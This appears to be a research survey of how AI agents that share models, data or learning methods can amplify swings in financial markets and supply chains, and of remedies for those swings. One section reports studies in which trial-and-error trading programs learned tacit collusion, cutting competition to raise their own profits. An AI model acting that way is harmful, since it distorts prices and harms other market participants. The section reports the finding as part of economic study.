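In the game Hansen and Lee used, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives its own private signal, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who follows the earlier trades regardless of the signal is herding. Hansen and Lee compared four LLMs with 32 finance professionals who had played the same game for a study published in 2009.

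The LLMs bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game. The professionals did so in 46% to 51%. The models differed widely. In the version with the 61% average, Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%.

The LLMs herded less than people partly because they overlooked useful evidence. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if its signal was bad, so it would have bought in the first case and sold in the second. But the earlier purchases suggested that other traders had received good signals. Given that evidence, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was the profitable choice either way.

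When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs in which rounds herding would be profitable, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the game's currency. Firms seeking that extra profit might also adjust their trading agents to herd when it is profitable. This would be harder for firms than it was for Hansen and Lee, because in a real market nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right.

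Hansen and Lee produced a much clearer case of shared error by making red the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of their usual meanings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, although the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If many funds had relied on the older model, they would all have sold on good news.

Hansen and Lee designed their game so that traders received independent signals, so the low rate of herding does not contradict Ross and colleagues. LLM traders that rely on their own information make a market more varied only if that information differs, but many funds buy the same data and read the same news.

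### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

In the next experiment, copies of one LLM disagreed even though they had identical information. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper published in May 2026 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studied 30 AI investors who each had to decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund early. Leaving paid 1. Staying could pay more, but the fund had to sell 1.25 units of its investments to pay each investor who left, and those who stayed bore the extra cost.

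Suppose the fund's investments will return 1.2. An investor who stays gets 1.20 if none of the other 29 leave, but about 0.79 if they all do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others decide, as in a bank run.

Each of the LLM investors was a separate copy of DeepSeek R1 with the same instructions and its randomness setting at zero. They all stayed when the fund was clearly strong and all left when it was clearly weak, but in between, some stayed and some left. Their written reasoning showed that they split because they made different assumptions about each other. Some assumed the others would cooperate by staying, some assumed the others would leave to be safe, and some assumed each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave.

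Anand and colleagues compared the LLMs with investors run by Q-learning, a simpler method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves that action's score for the situation part of the way towards the payoff it received. It usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as training continues.

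The Q-learning investors coordinated much better than the LLMs. They all left when the fund's strength was below a certain level and all stayed when it was above that level. But they left far too often once the researchers added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing, even though the average payoff from staying was the same. The LLMs hardly changed their decisions, because they calculated the average payoff.

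The Q-learning investors made this mistake because they stayed less often after a bad result, which gave them fewer chances to learn that it was unusual. Suppose the score for staying is 1.1 and leaving always pays 1. In these experiments, one failure of the fund cuts the score for staying by a tenth, to 0.99. Leaving then has the higher score, and because the program experiments less and less, it may not stay often enough to correct the score for staying. Each program learned from its own results, but they all made the same error because they learned in the same way. In some cases they left even when staying would have been better whatever the others did.

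When Anand and colleagues gave each LLM a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the LLMs began to reason in the same way. In the borderline case whose reasoning the researchers analysed, every LLM assumed that each of the others would leave if its estimate fell below some threshold. Because their estimates differed, fourteen stayed and sixteen left. The Q-learning investors still left too often when the estimates were imprecise, but they no longer all left together.

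The LLM results come from a single model, so a different model might settle on one assumption about the other investors and avoid the disagreement. The Q-learning programs trained for 500,000 rounds, with about 100,000 random trials each. No real fund goes through that many crises, so a firm would have to train such a program largely in simulation. The program's errors would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

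### Traders that read the market in the same way

Two traders can disagree in normal times and still overlook the same danger. Suppose two funds reduce each day's market data to two numbers, the recent price trend and the trading volume. One fund gives more weight to the trend and the other to the volume, so their forecasts often differ. But neither number measures how much other investors have borrowed, so both funds will miss the danger if heavy borrowing is about to force a sell-off.

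Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, turn this idea into a model. Each trader first converts market data into a set of features, then weights the features to make a forecast. Qiu and Han show that the difference between two traders' forecasts has an upper limit:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in features

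C₁ and C₂ are constants. As the features become more alike, the second term shrinks, and only the different weights can make the forecasts differ.

The planned simulations vary how similar the traders' features are. They also vary how much the traders differ in their caution and in how fast they learn, to check that neither explains the result. A further test compares two groups of traders. Forecasts differ by the same average amount within each group, but only one group uses similar features. Both groups trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks.

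Qiu and Han expect the group with similar features to be less stable under stress. Similar forecasts would produce smooth price trends, and the resulting low measured risk would encourage traders to build positions that a shock would force them all to cut. Qiu and Han also expect the danger to rise sharply before the traders' features become identical.

Qiu and Han's draft contains no simulation results, so these are still hypotheses, although they treat the danger point as established in their conclusion. The formula doesn't prove that a danger point exists, because traders with identical features can still disagree if their weights differ enough. The simulated market also becomes harder to trade in as dealers' holdings grow, which builds in some amplification. Qiu and Han plan to run the simulation without this effect as a check.

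### Speculators that learn to cooperate

AI traders may also act alike because doing so is profitable. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares. The table shows what the first speculator earns.

| | Second buys 3,000 | Second buys 4,000 |
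|---|---|---|
| **First buys 3,000** | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| **First buys 4,000** | $20,000 | $16,000 |

Each speculator earns more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does, so when they compete they make $16,000 each. If both held back, they would make $18,000 each, but the price would be less accurate because it would rise only to $106 instead of $108.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the speculators in a simulated market with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs often learned to hold back their trading, without communicating or being told to cooperate. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that this happened in two ways, one of which occurred when there was little random trading. In that case, a program that bought too much moved the price noticeably and the others responded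 by trading aggressively, so the programs learned to avoid provoking that response.

When there was a lot of random trading, a few unlucky losses made the programs stop trading aggressively, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, neither process worked and the programs competed.

In a second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the three economists used programs that also anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. After good news, these programs bought together and pushed the price above the share's true value. Investors who buy when prices rise followed them. The programs then sold together at a profit, and the price fell sharply. These swings did not require anyone to misjudge the share's value.

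Coordination among AI traders differs from shared error mainly in how it affects their profits. Funds that make the same wrong forecast usually lose money when the price corrects, so each would gain from a better forecast. Speculators that coordinate successfully make money because they act together, and better forecasts would not give them a reason to stop. Profits could help regulators tell the two apart, as could the way traders respond when one of them breaks the pattern.

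The difference is less clear when there is a lot of random trading. Programs that avoid aggressive trades after bad luck have learned a false lesson, much like Anand and colleagues' investors that left the fund too soon. But this lesson raised profits, so a shared error could look like coordination, as with rent-setting software.

Goldstein argues that such experiments apply well to real markets because being in a laboratory doesn't change how the programs behave, as it can with people. But a program may still learn something different in a real market, where rivals come and go and change their methods.

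### What would reconcile the results

The table compares what the agents had in common in each study.

| Study | Agents | What they shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Copies of one LLM, plus random traders | Model, similar portfolios and commentary | Accurate prices until the commentary was false |
| Hansen and Lee | Four LLMs | View of past trades, but not private signals | Less herding than people, except when told it would pay |
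| Anand and colleagues | 30 copies of one LLM | Model, instructions and facts about the fund | Disagreement in borderline cases |
| Anand and colleagues | 30 Q-learning investors | Learning method | Too many left when the fund could fail |
| Dou and colleagues | Trial-and-error speculators | Learning method and knowledge of the asset's value | Less competition and higher profits |
| Qiu and Han | Forecasting programs | Features drawn from market data | None yet, though they expect larger crashes |

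Shared information had opposite effects on the LLMs in two of these experiments. False commentary made many of the traders in Ross and colleagues' market err together, while identical facts left the investors in Anand and colleagues' fund divided. The tasks explain the difference. The traders only had to judge what the share was worth, and the commentary supplied an answer. The investors already knew how strong the fund was but had to guess what the other investors would do, which the shared facts did not reveal.

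Researchers could separate the effects of shared models and shared information by running the same market four ways, with either one LLM or several, and with either the same commentary for every trader or different commentary for each. The traders should start with different portfolios, and the commentary should contain evidence without telling them what to do. If assets are mispriced whenever traders share commentary, even with several LLMs, shared information is the main problem. If they are mispriced mainly when all traders use one LLM, even with separate commentary, the main problem is the shared model.

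Each version would need many runs. Ross and colleagues ran each of theirs only three to five times, and Saxena and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form in markets of LLM traders. The researchers should also include a period of severe losses. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when a market is under stress.

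### How much real trading AI agents do

Computers carry out much of today's trading, but usually by following rules that people wrote. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which described algorithmic trading as pervasive in 2020. Anand and colleagues report that large investors already use AI to process market data and suggest trades, and that AI tools are becoming more common among individual investors.

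No one knows how often AI agents make the final decision. Goldstein says that no available data show which market participants use which algorithms. Anand and colleagues write that Q-learning is already widely used in algorithmic trading, while Goldstein treats programs that learn their own strategies as a likely next step. At a conference in June 2026, Hansen and Lee said that AI adoption was in its early stages and that its effects on whole markets had yet to appear.

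LLMs may influence trading without placing any orders. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study in which Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to measure the chatbot's influence. The study found that investors rely on ChatGPT enough for it to affect trading decisions and market outcomes. Gensler and Bailey's worry about standardised advice from chatbots therefore applies even where people make the final decisions.

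## Models that learn from data they helped create

Most of the LLMs in the ordering and trading experiments stayed the same throughout. Firms, however, retrain their forecasting models on recent sales, orders and prices, which their own earlier decisions helped produce. A mistake can therefore enter the data and reappear in the next forecast.

### Demand that sales records miss

Suppose 100 customers a week want to buy a fan from a shop, but a late delivery leaves it with only 80, and it sells them all. If its planning system forecasts the same sales for next week and stocks exactly that many, the shop will sell 80 again. From then on, the forecast will match sales every week, while the shop turns away 20 customers a week.

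Statisticians call such records censored. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that recorded sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller, so the records understate demand whenever it exceeds stock.

If demand varies, the forecast can fall even without a late delivery. Suppose customers want 80 fans in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half, and the shop stocks the average number it expects to sell. It starts with 100, so it sells 80 in some weeks and 100 in others, an average of 90. After the model retrains on those sales, the shop stocks 90 and sells 85 on average, then stocks 85 and sells 82.5. Stock keeps falling towards 80, where the shop fails to meet a fifth of demand.

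Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year at a shop that restocked daily and forecast demand by exponential smoothing. Its stock levels fell systematically after it ran out. This did not happen with a method that treats sales on a sold-out day as the minimum demand for that day. Ordinary exponential smoothing was also less biased when the shop aimed to run out on only 1% of days instead of 20%, because sales reflect more of the demand when the shop holds more stock.

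Pedregal and Trapero call the downward spiral unrealistic because any inventory manager would notice it and correct the forecasts. That protection is weaker if a firm has automated its ordering.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, measured the bias in real data from 898 stores of the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, where most of the team work. The stores usually restocked at 6 a.m., and by 8 p.m. the chance that a product had run out was 26%. A forecasting model trained on raw sales predicted demand 7.37% too low, or 11.46% too low for popular products. When the researchers estimated the missing sales before training the same model, its forecasts were 0.6% to 2.8% too high. The correction worked less well for slow sellers. With one method of estimating the missing sales, a simpler model's forecasts went from 1% too low to 12% too high.

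Stockouts were more common in wet weather, which Wang and colleagues attribute to shoppers moving online. This could make different firms' forecasting errors similar. If one grocer runs out, some of its customers buy from a rival, which then records the demand. But if every grocer runs out on the same rainy evening, none of them records the unmet demand, and all their models learn to underpredict demand.

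A firm can correct for stockouts only if it knows when they happened. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses LLMs to write ordering rules, drew on retail data that lacked reliable daily stock figures, so the researchers had to infer stockouts from unusually low sales.

### Orders that overstate demand

A shortage can distort a supplier's records in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) models a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. When both are out of stock, a customer can order from both, then cancel one order when the other arrives. Suppose 1,000 customers a month want a router and 400 of them order from both distributors. The distributors record 1,400 orders. If the manufacturer trains its forecasting model on those orders and expands production to match, it will make 400 routers too many each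 month once the shortage ends.

Armony and Plambeck prove that a manufacturer unaware of duplicate orders overestimates both demand and customers' tendency to cancel. It may build too little capacity in the short term, but if demand is stable, it eventually builds too much. They conclude that such errors contributed to Cisco's 2001 write-off, which the economic downturn alone does not explain. Plambeck told the trade publication MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers had also had trouble with duplicate orders.

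Overestimates are easier to discover than underestimates. Once the manufacturer has plenty of routers, customers stop placing duplicate orders and the records show actual demand. The shop with 80 fans gets no such correction, because the customers it turns away leave no record. Even after the duplicate router orders stop, a model that looks for yearly patterns might forecast the same inflated orders a year later.

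### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again.

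Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends partly on sensitivity, ε, which is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by how far, on average, the data points would have to move to turn the old data into the new. In the shop with variable demand, stocking 10 more fans raises recorded sales by 10 in half the weeks. The average shift is 5, so the sensitivity is 5/10, or 0.5.

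Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here β limits how quickly the slope of the error measure can change as the data or the model changes, and γ is the error measure's least curvature around its lowest point. For a forecast of one number judged by squared error, β and γ are equal, so only the sensitivity matters. The shop's stock starts 20 fans above its resting point of 80, and each retraining halves the gap. The onion growers who all forecast last season's price have a sensitivity of 1.5, so their swings grow. In both cases the sensitivity equals the size of the feedback gain.

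But a stable model can still be a bad one. When the shop stocks 80 fans, its forecast exactly matches the sales it records. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, stable models come close to the lowest possible error on the data they produce, but a low error on those data doesn't make the forecast of demand accurate if the data leave out a fifth of it.

One way retraining can fail to settle is by cycling. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever as the model is retrained. Similarly, a bar fills up whenever everyone expects it to be empty.

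Even if the data respond only slightly to the model, retraining may never settle when the error measure has no curvature, because the best choice is then always an extreme. For example, a fund might always either buy or sell as much as it can. If its buying slightly lowers later returns and its selling slightly raises them, it switches sides each time it retrains its model. Neural networks generally lack the curvature that the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not directly cover most current AI.

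*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, a system could choose at random between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Each outcome would then occur half the time, making 0.5 the best forecast, so neither version would need much correction.

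A similar loop affects LLMs trained on text that earlier LLMs wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes the concern about "model collapse", in which repeated training on such text makes some kinds of content disappear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, review a proof that retraining still stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough.

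### Many firms learning from the same data

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to several learners. One of its examples is a group of competing map apps. Each app forecasts travel times and recommends routes, drivers follow the recommendations, and all the apps then retrain on the resulting traffic.

The condition for many firms resembles the one for a single learner. Each firm has its own value of ε × β / γ, where ε is now the sensitivity of that firm's data to all the firms' models together. Retraining settles if the squares of these values add up to less than 1. Firms that are harmless individually can therefore cause instability as a group. Suppose each one-cent rise in an onion grower's forecast lowers the price by 0.15 cents. For identical growers, the condition requires their combined influence to be below 1. With six growers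 it is 0.9 and prices settle, but with seven it is 1.05 and the swings grow.

This can happen even when growers start with different forecasts. If their first forecasts range from 90 to 110 but they all then use last season's price as their forecast, they will agree from the second season on. Learning from shared data removes their initial differences, though their forecasts can still differ if they learn in different ways or at different times.

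The timing of retraining alone can determine whether prices settle. The table compares two versions of the earlier onion market, both with a combined influence of 1.5. In the first, all growers update their forecasts every season, and in the second, half the growers update one season and the other half the next.

| Season | Price if all update together | Price if halves take turns |
|---|---|---|
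| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 107.0 |
| 5 | 150.6 | 96.1 |

When the halves take turns, the swings eventually fade, even though every grower uses the same method and the same data.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied firms that adjust their models in steps instead of refitting them completely. Their example was hedge funds whose trading moves the prices they predict. For a given level of influence, small enough steps lead all the firms to a stable point that is also the best available. But if all the firms use the same fixed step size, a large enough combined influence produces chaos, in which tiny differences in starting point lead to very different paths.

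In their simulation, a number between 0 and 1 describes the firms' shared model, and the stable value is 0.7. With a step size of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, their formula takes the model from 0.2 to 0.998, then to 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The same formula implies that the model would settle with eight firms that have an influence of 1 each but would keep swinging with nine. These are strong effects, since an influence of 14 means that when all the firms shift their models together, the relationship they are trying to predict shifts 14 times as far in the opposite direction.

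In the proof of chaos, every firm starts with the same model and step size, so their models stay identical and the firms act as one very large learner. Similarity makes the firms' effects on the data add up instead of partly cancelling. Piliouras and Yu do not show how different the firms would have to be to prevent chaos.

### Why a market might not recover

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines this loop with similar forecasts and the loss of human skill. In the model, AI traders make some of the same errors, so together they push an asset's price away from its true value. The true value then moves part of the way toward the price. For example, a company may have to pay more to borrow after its share price falls. The AI's pessimistic forecast now looks justified, which encourages firms to rely on the AI more. Meng and Chen call this a "competence illusion".

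They calculate that the process multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), where

r = (share of firms using AI × similarity of their signals × strength of feedback) / price impact

Meng and Chen use estimates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28 for the three terms in the numerator and put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. However, because the formula divides by price impact, the danger rises when trades move prices less, which is the opposite of what happens in the forced-selling loop. Meng and Chen also describe a fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, but by their own definition it means a deeper market. The loss estimates are therefore hard to rely on.

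Their main conclusion is that a market may not recover until its use of AI falls far below the level at which the market became fragile. Suppose a firm values its staff's judgement at 10 points, and AI at 7 points plus 1 for every 10% of its rivals that use it. AI might become more attractive as rivals adopt it because managers who depart from the crowd and lose money risk dismissal. Firms then switch to AI once more than 30% of their rivals have done so. After the staff have gone some years without practice, their judgement is worth only 8 points, so firms switch back only if fewer than 10% of their rivals still use AI.

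Meng and Chen prove that, within a class of models, the two levels differ only if something changes gradually while AI use is high. They propose skill loss, but accept that slow changes in firms' organisation or debts could have a similar effect.

They also say that without skill loss the market would recover as soon as the pressure to conform eased. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same conditions can support two stable states. In the example, AI is worth 17 points to a firm when every rival uses it, so no firm would stop using it alone, even if its staff had lost no skill. Recovery would require more than 70% of firms to stop together, or more than 90% with skill loss. Skill loss therefore makes recovery harder but is not the only obstacle.

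The evidence for skill loss comes from outside finance. Meng and Chen cite research on how people forget unused skills, including airline pilots who rely on automation, and take their rate of skill decline from it. In their simulation, the move to widespread AI use took about eight years and the move back took more than fifteen, but the ratio depends on the assumed rate of decline. They acknowledge that traders may just be paying less attention to tasks the AI handles, in which case their skills could return quickly. Researchers could test this by measuring how fast analysts' accuracy recovers when they lose access to AI, as happened during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT.

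### Evidence from working systems

Meng and Chen tested whether the holdings that large American investment managers report each quarter were becoming more similar. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical proportions, the average similarity of two portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period to 2022. It reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis. The rise coincided with more mentions of AI in company filings, but mentions are a poor measure of use, and the comparison ends around the time ChatGPT was released. Index investing and the growth of a few technology companies could also make portfolios more alike.

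The figures provide even less evidence about feedback. Meng and Chen infer its strength from how long prices stay away from estimated values, but they admit that this duration also reflects ordinary learning and shared shocks. Their model generated their figures for price movements within a day.

The Dingdong data show that stockouts bias a real retailer's forecasts, but the data cover only three months and do not show whether the bias grows with each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records but simulated how borrowers would react to the bank's model.

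None of these studies followed a working system through several rounds of retraining. A grocer could run such a study by overstocking a random selection of stores, so that sales there nearly matched demand. If forecasts trained on the other stores' sales fell further below demand with each retraining, the loop would be the likely cause. Testing whether several firms' loops reinforce one another would be harder, because researchers would also need to know when competitors retrain their models and on what data.

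## What reduces the swings, and who can require it

In the opening example, the factory's orders swung less when all twenty retailers restocked more slowly than when half of their forecasts were corrected. Firms can therefore reduce the swings without making their forecasts more varied.

### Making forecasts less alike

Variety lowers the correlation between firms' errors, and with it the variance floor. How far it does so depends on what the firms vary. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI wealth advisers and gave a formula for how many independent decision-makers a large crowd of their clients amounts to:

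effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

In the formula, h is the share of the variation in clients' views that comes from their own circumstances, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider. Kohli assumed an h of 0.4, based c (0.48) on Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, and calculated H (0.66) from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. The table shows the formula's results when one of these values changes.

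| Change | Effective number |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Ten providers of equal size | 3.1 |
| An unlimited number of equal providers | 3.5 |
| Same providers, but h doubled to 0.8 | 6.1 |

If each forecast stayed equally accurate, switching to ten equal providers would shrink the typical error in the average forecast by about 20%. Doubling the part that comes from private information would shrink it by about 40%. This fits Ross and colleagues' warning that more providers would not address the main cause of correlated trading.

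A retailer's private information might be advance bookings or a list of local events. It costs money to collect, and it helps only if it predicts sales. Adding random noise to every forecast would also lower the correlation between forecast errors, but it would leave the shared part of the error unchanged. An ensemble of models has a similar limit, because averaging reduces only the errors that the models do not share.

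Since a firm gains little from being different, someone else might have to require it. A cap on each vendor's market share would be the simplest rule, but it reduces the swings the least in this calculation, and vendors with different names may sell the same underlying model.

### Spreading out the response

Firms that share a forecast can still act on it at different times. Suppose each of the twenty fan retailers updates its stock target every four weeks, with five updating each week, and in other weeks orders only what it sold. After the hot weekend, five retailers order 160 fans and fifteen order 110, so the factory receives orders for 2,450 instead of 3,200. Four weeks later those five retailers bring their targets back down, and orders fall to 1,750 instead of 1,000. Staggered updates also make retailers slower to respond to a lasting change. If the higher sales had continued, some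 retailers would have waited three weeks before starting to build up stock.

Firms can also act at different thresholds. Germany made this kind of change to its solar panels. Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use. German rules once required small solar installations to switch off if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid carries, did the switching.

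The rule was harmless while solar power was rare. But by 2011, the installations could together produce far more than the 3 gigawatts that European grid operators kept ready to replace a sudden loss of supply. On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency could have led the inverters, all working as intended, to switch off at once and cause a blackout.

A German ordinance of 2012 required grid operators to refit about 315,000 solar installations. Technicians either spread the switch-off points over a range of higher frequencies or made the inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. Suppose panels are producing 9 gigawatts when the frequency reaches 50.3 Hz. The grid would have lost all 9 under the old rule, but it loses only 4%, or 0.36 gigawatts, under the gradual one. In 2011 the consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart estimated that a refit would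 cost between €65 million and €175 million in total.

The refit changed only the control rule. The inverters still came from the same makers and responded to the same frequency. Varied thresholds would be harder to maintain in a financial market, where funds compete. A fund that waits for a 10% fall before it sells gets a worse price than one that sells after 5%, so each fund has a reason to set a tighter limit than its rivals. The German authorities also knew which devices had the fault, whereas nobody has a list of the settings in firms' planning systems.

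### Ordering less than the full shortfall

Smoothing orders reduces amplification directly. Suppose a retailer sells about 100 fans a week, with random variation, and always forecasts 100. Its shortfall is the gap between its target and its stock, including goods on order. Each week it orders 100 fans plus a fraction f of the shortfall. The rest carries over, and any unexpected sales add to it:

new shortfall = (1 − f) × old shortfall + unexpected sales

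Let s² be the variance of weekly sales and V the variance of the shortfall. In the long run V is the same every week, so V = (1 − f)²V + s², which gives V = s² / [f(2 − f)]. Only the correction makes orders vary, and it is f times the shortfall:

variance of orders = f²V = s² × f / (2 − f)

If the retailer corrects a fifth of the shortfall each week, the variance of its orders is a ninth of the variance of its sales. But its stock now varies more, because part of each shortfall remains after the order. If the target covers L weeks,

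variance of stock = L s² + (1 − f)²V

The retailer has to keep more safety stock to avoid running out more often than before. The table shows how much more it needs, assuming unexpected sales follow a bell curve.

| Share of shortfall corrected each week | Standard deviation of orders, compared with sales | Extra safety stock, one-week lead time | Extra safety stock, four-week lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
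| All | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 58% | 8% | 3% |
| A fifth | 33% | 37% | 16% |
| A tenth | 23% | 77% | 36% |

Correcting half the shortfall removes 42% of the variation in orders and requires at most 8% more safety stock. After that, each further reduction requires a larger increase in safety stock.

Smoothing works equally well whether or not firms err together, so nobody has to measure how similar their systems are. If fifty retailers each correct a fifth of their shortfalls, the standard deviation of their total orders falls to a third of the standard deviation of their total sales, however correlated the retailers are.

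When a retailer smooths its orders, it pays for extra stock while the factory gets steadier orders. A supplier could share the benefit by offering a discount for orders that stay within an agreed range. Smoothing also delays the response to a real change in demand, and it can't remove all the variation if the forecast itself keeps changing sharply.

### Capping orders

A supplier can cap orders without its customers' cooperation. Suppose the fan factory accepts orders for no more than 125 fans per retailer per week. After the hot weekend, it receives orders for 2,500 fans in the first week and 1,700 in the second, instead of 3,200 and 1,000. If sales had really risen to 110 a week at each retailer, the retailers would have ordered 125 fans each for three weeks and reached their new targets in the fourth. The factory can set this cap without knowing total demand in advance, unlike the spending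 cap that steadied AI agents in the Beer Game.

During a shortage, a cap can also remove the motive for inflated orders. Lee and colleagues recommended dividing scarce goods according to customers' past sales instead of their current orders. A buyer that needs 700 chips then gains nothing by ordering 1,000, but a growing company gets too little and a shrinking one too much.

Sharing shop sales with suppliers helps here too, because a supplier that can see its customers' sales can tell a real rise in demand from a rush to stock up. In the four-stage example, sharing this data cut the factory's bullwhip ratio from about 38 to 9.

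### Testing the remedies on simulated investors

Kohli compared remedies for finance in a single simulated market of 20 shares, whose underlying returns came from blocks of real American price data from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, AI advisers managed 5% of the market. The advisers followed programmed rules and were not LLMs, but Kohli set the correlation between their views to match measurements of real models.

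Each adviser's view of the shares combined a part common to all providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client, and also extrapolated recent price trends. Advisers acted on their views only when clients consulted them, which happened more often after large price movements, but risk checks ran every day. Half the advisers cut a client's holdings when volatility passed a set level, and 30% of advisers halved them when the client had lost more than 15% from the peak.

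Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading pushed the market down over five days, and used the fall that only 1% of periods exceeded. This figure was 0.62% when advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It grew more slowly than the advisers' share because price impact in the model rises with the square root of the volume traded. The figure for the AI advisers was 1.5 to 1.9 times that for an older kind of automated adviser, which had the same views but reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates.

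Overall volatility was 19.5% a year without AI advisers and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator watching volatility alone would have missed the danger.

### An index of fragility

Kohli proposed an index that regulators could calculate from total trading and public prices:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − gain)

Y measures price impact, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the advisers' daily net trading, as a share of market volume. If Y is 1, σ is 1.2%, q is 4% and the feedback gain is close to zero, the index is 24 hundredths of a percent. If q rises to 16%, the index doubles to 48.

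To test the index, Kohli generated 240 markets with different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each simulation, and used it to predict the severity of the worst falls in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in severity. The advisers' market share explained 23%, the correlation between their views explained 12%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

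The predictions were still rough, missing by 0.39 percentage points on average when the typical fall was 0.87%. Leaving out the feedback gain made no difference, probably because the gain was small in most of the simulated markets. The index might therefore work less well in a market close to a spiral, where regulators would need it most.

### Which changes reduced the selling

The table shows how each remedy affects the worst falls and clients' risk-adjusted returns. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

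| Remedy | Change in worst falls | Change in clients' returns, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | 0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personal views (h = 0.8) | +6% ± 3 | 0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise added to views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | 0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Cap on the advisers' total trading | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Varied risk limits | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
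| Last three together | −63% ± 4 | 0.36 ± 0.34 |

The cap took effect once the advisers' net trading reached 20% of daily volume, and then limited that trading to 10%. It applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with slower trades and varied limits.

Varying the advisers' views had so little effect because the views mainly affected which shares they preferred. An adviser that liked one share sold another to buy it, so even identical views moved money between shares within the market. Risk limits, by contrast, made advisers sell everything at once. When Kohli had the advisers act more strongly on their views, individual share prices diverged more, but the market's worst falls stayed about the same.

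Differing views could even make a general sell-off slightly worse, because of the square-root rule for price impact. Suppose clients with similar views have bought four units of share A and sold four of share B. A's price is up by √4, or 2, and B's is down by 2, so the average has not changed. If risk limits then force the sale of one unit of each, A is up by √3 and B is down by √5, so the average falls by only about 0.25. If the clients' views had differed and their trades had cancelled out, neither price would have moved beforehand, and the same forced sale would have lowered both by 1. The effect depends on the square-root rule, since similar views made no clear difference when Kohli made price impact proportional to volume.

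Using more providers protects against a fault in one of them, but not against false news that all of them read. Kohli fed advisers false bad news for five days. When the news reached only the provider with 80% of clients, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many providers there were.

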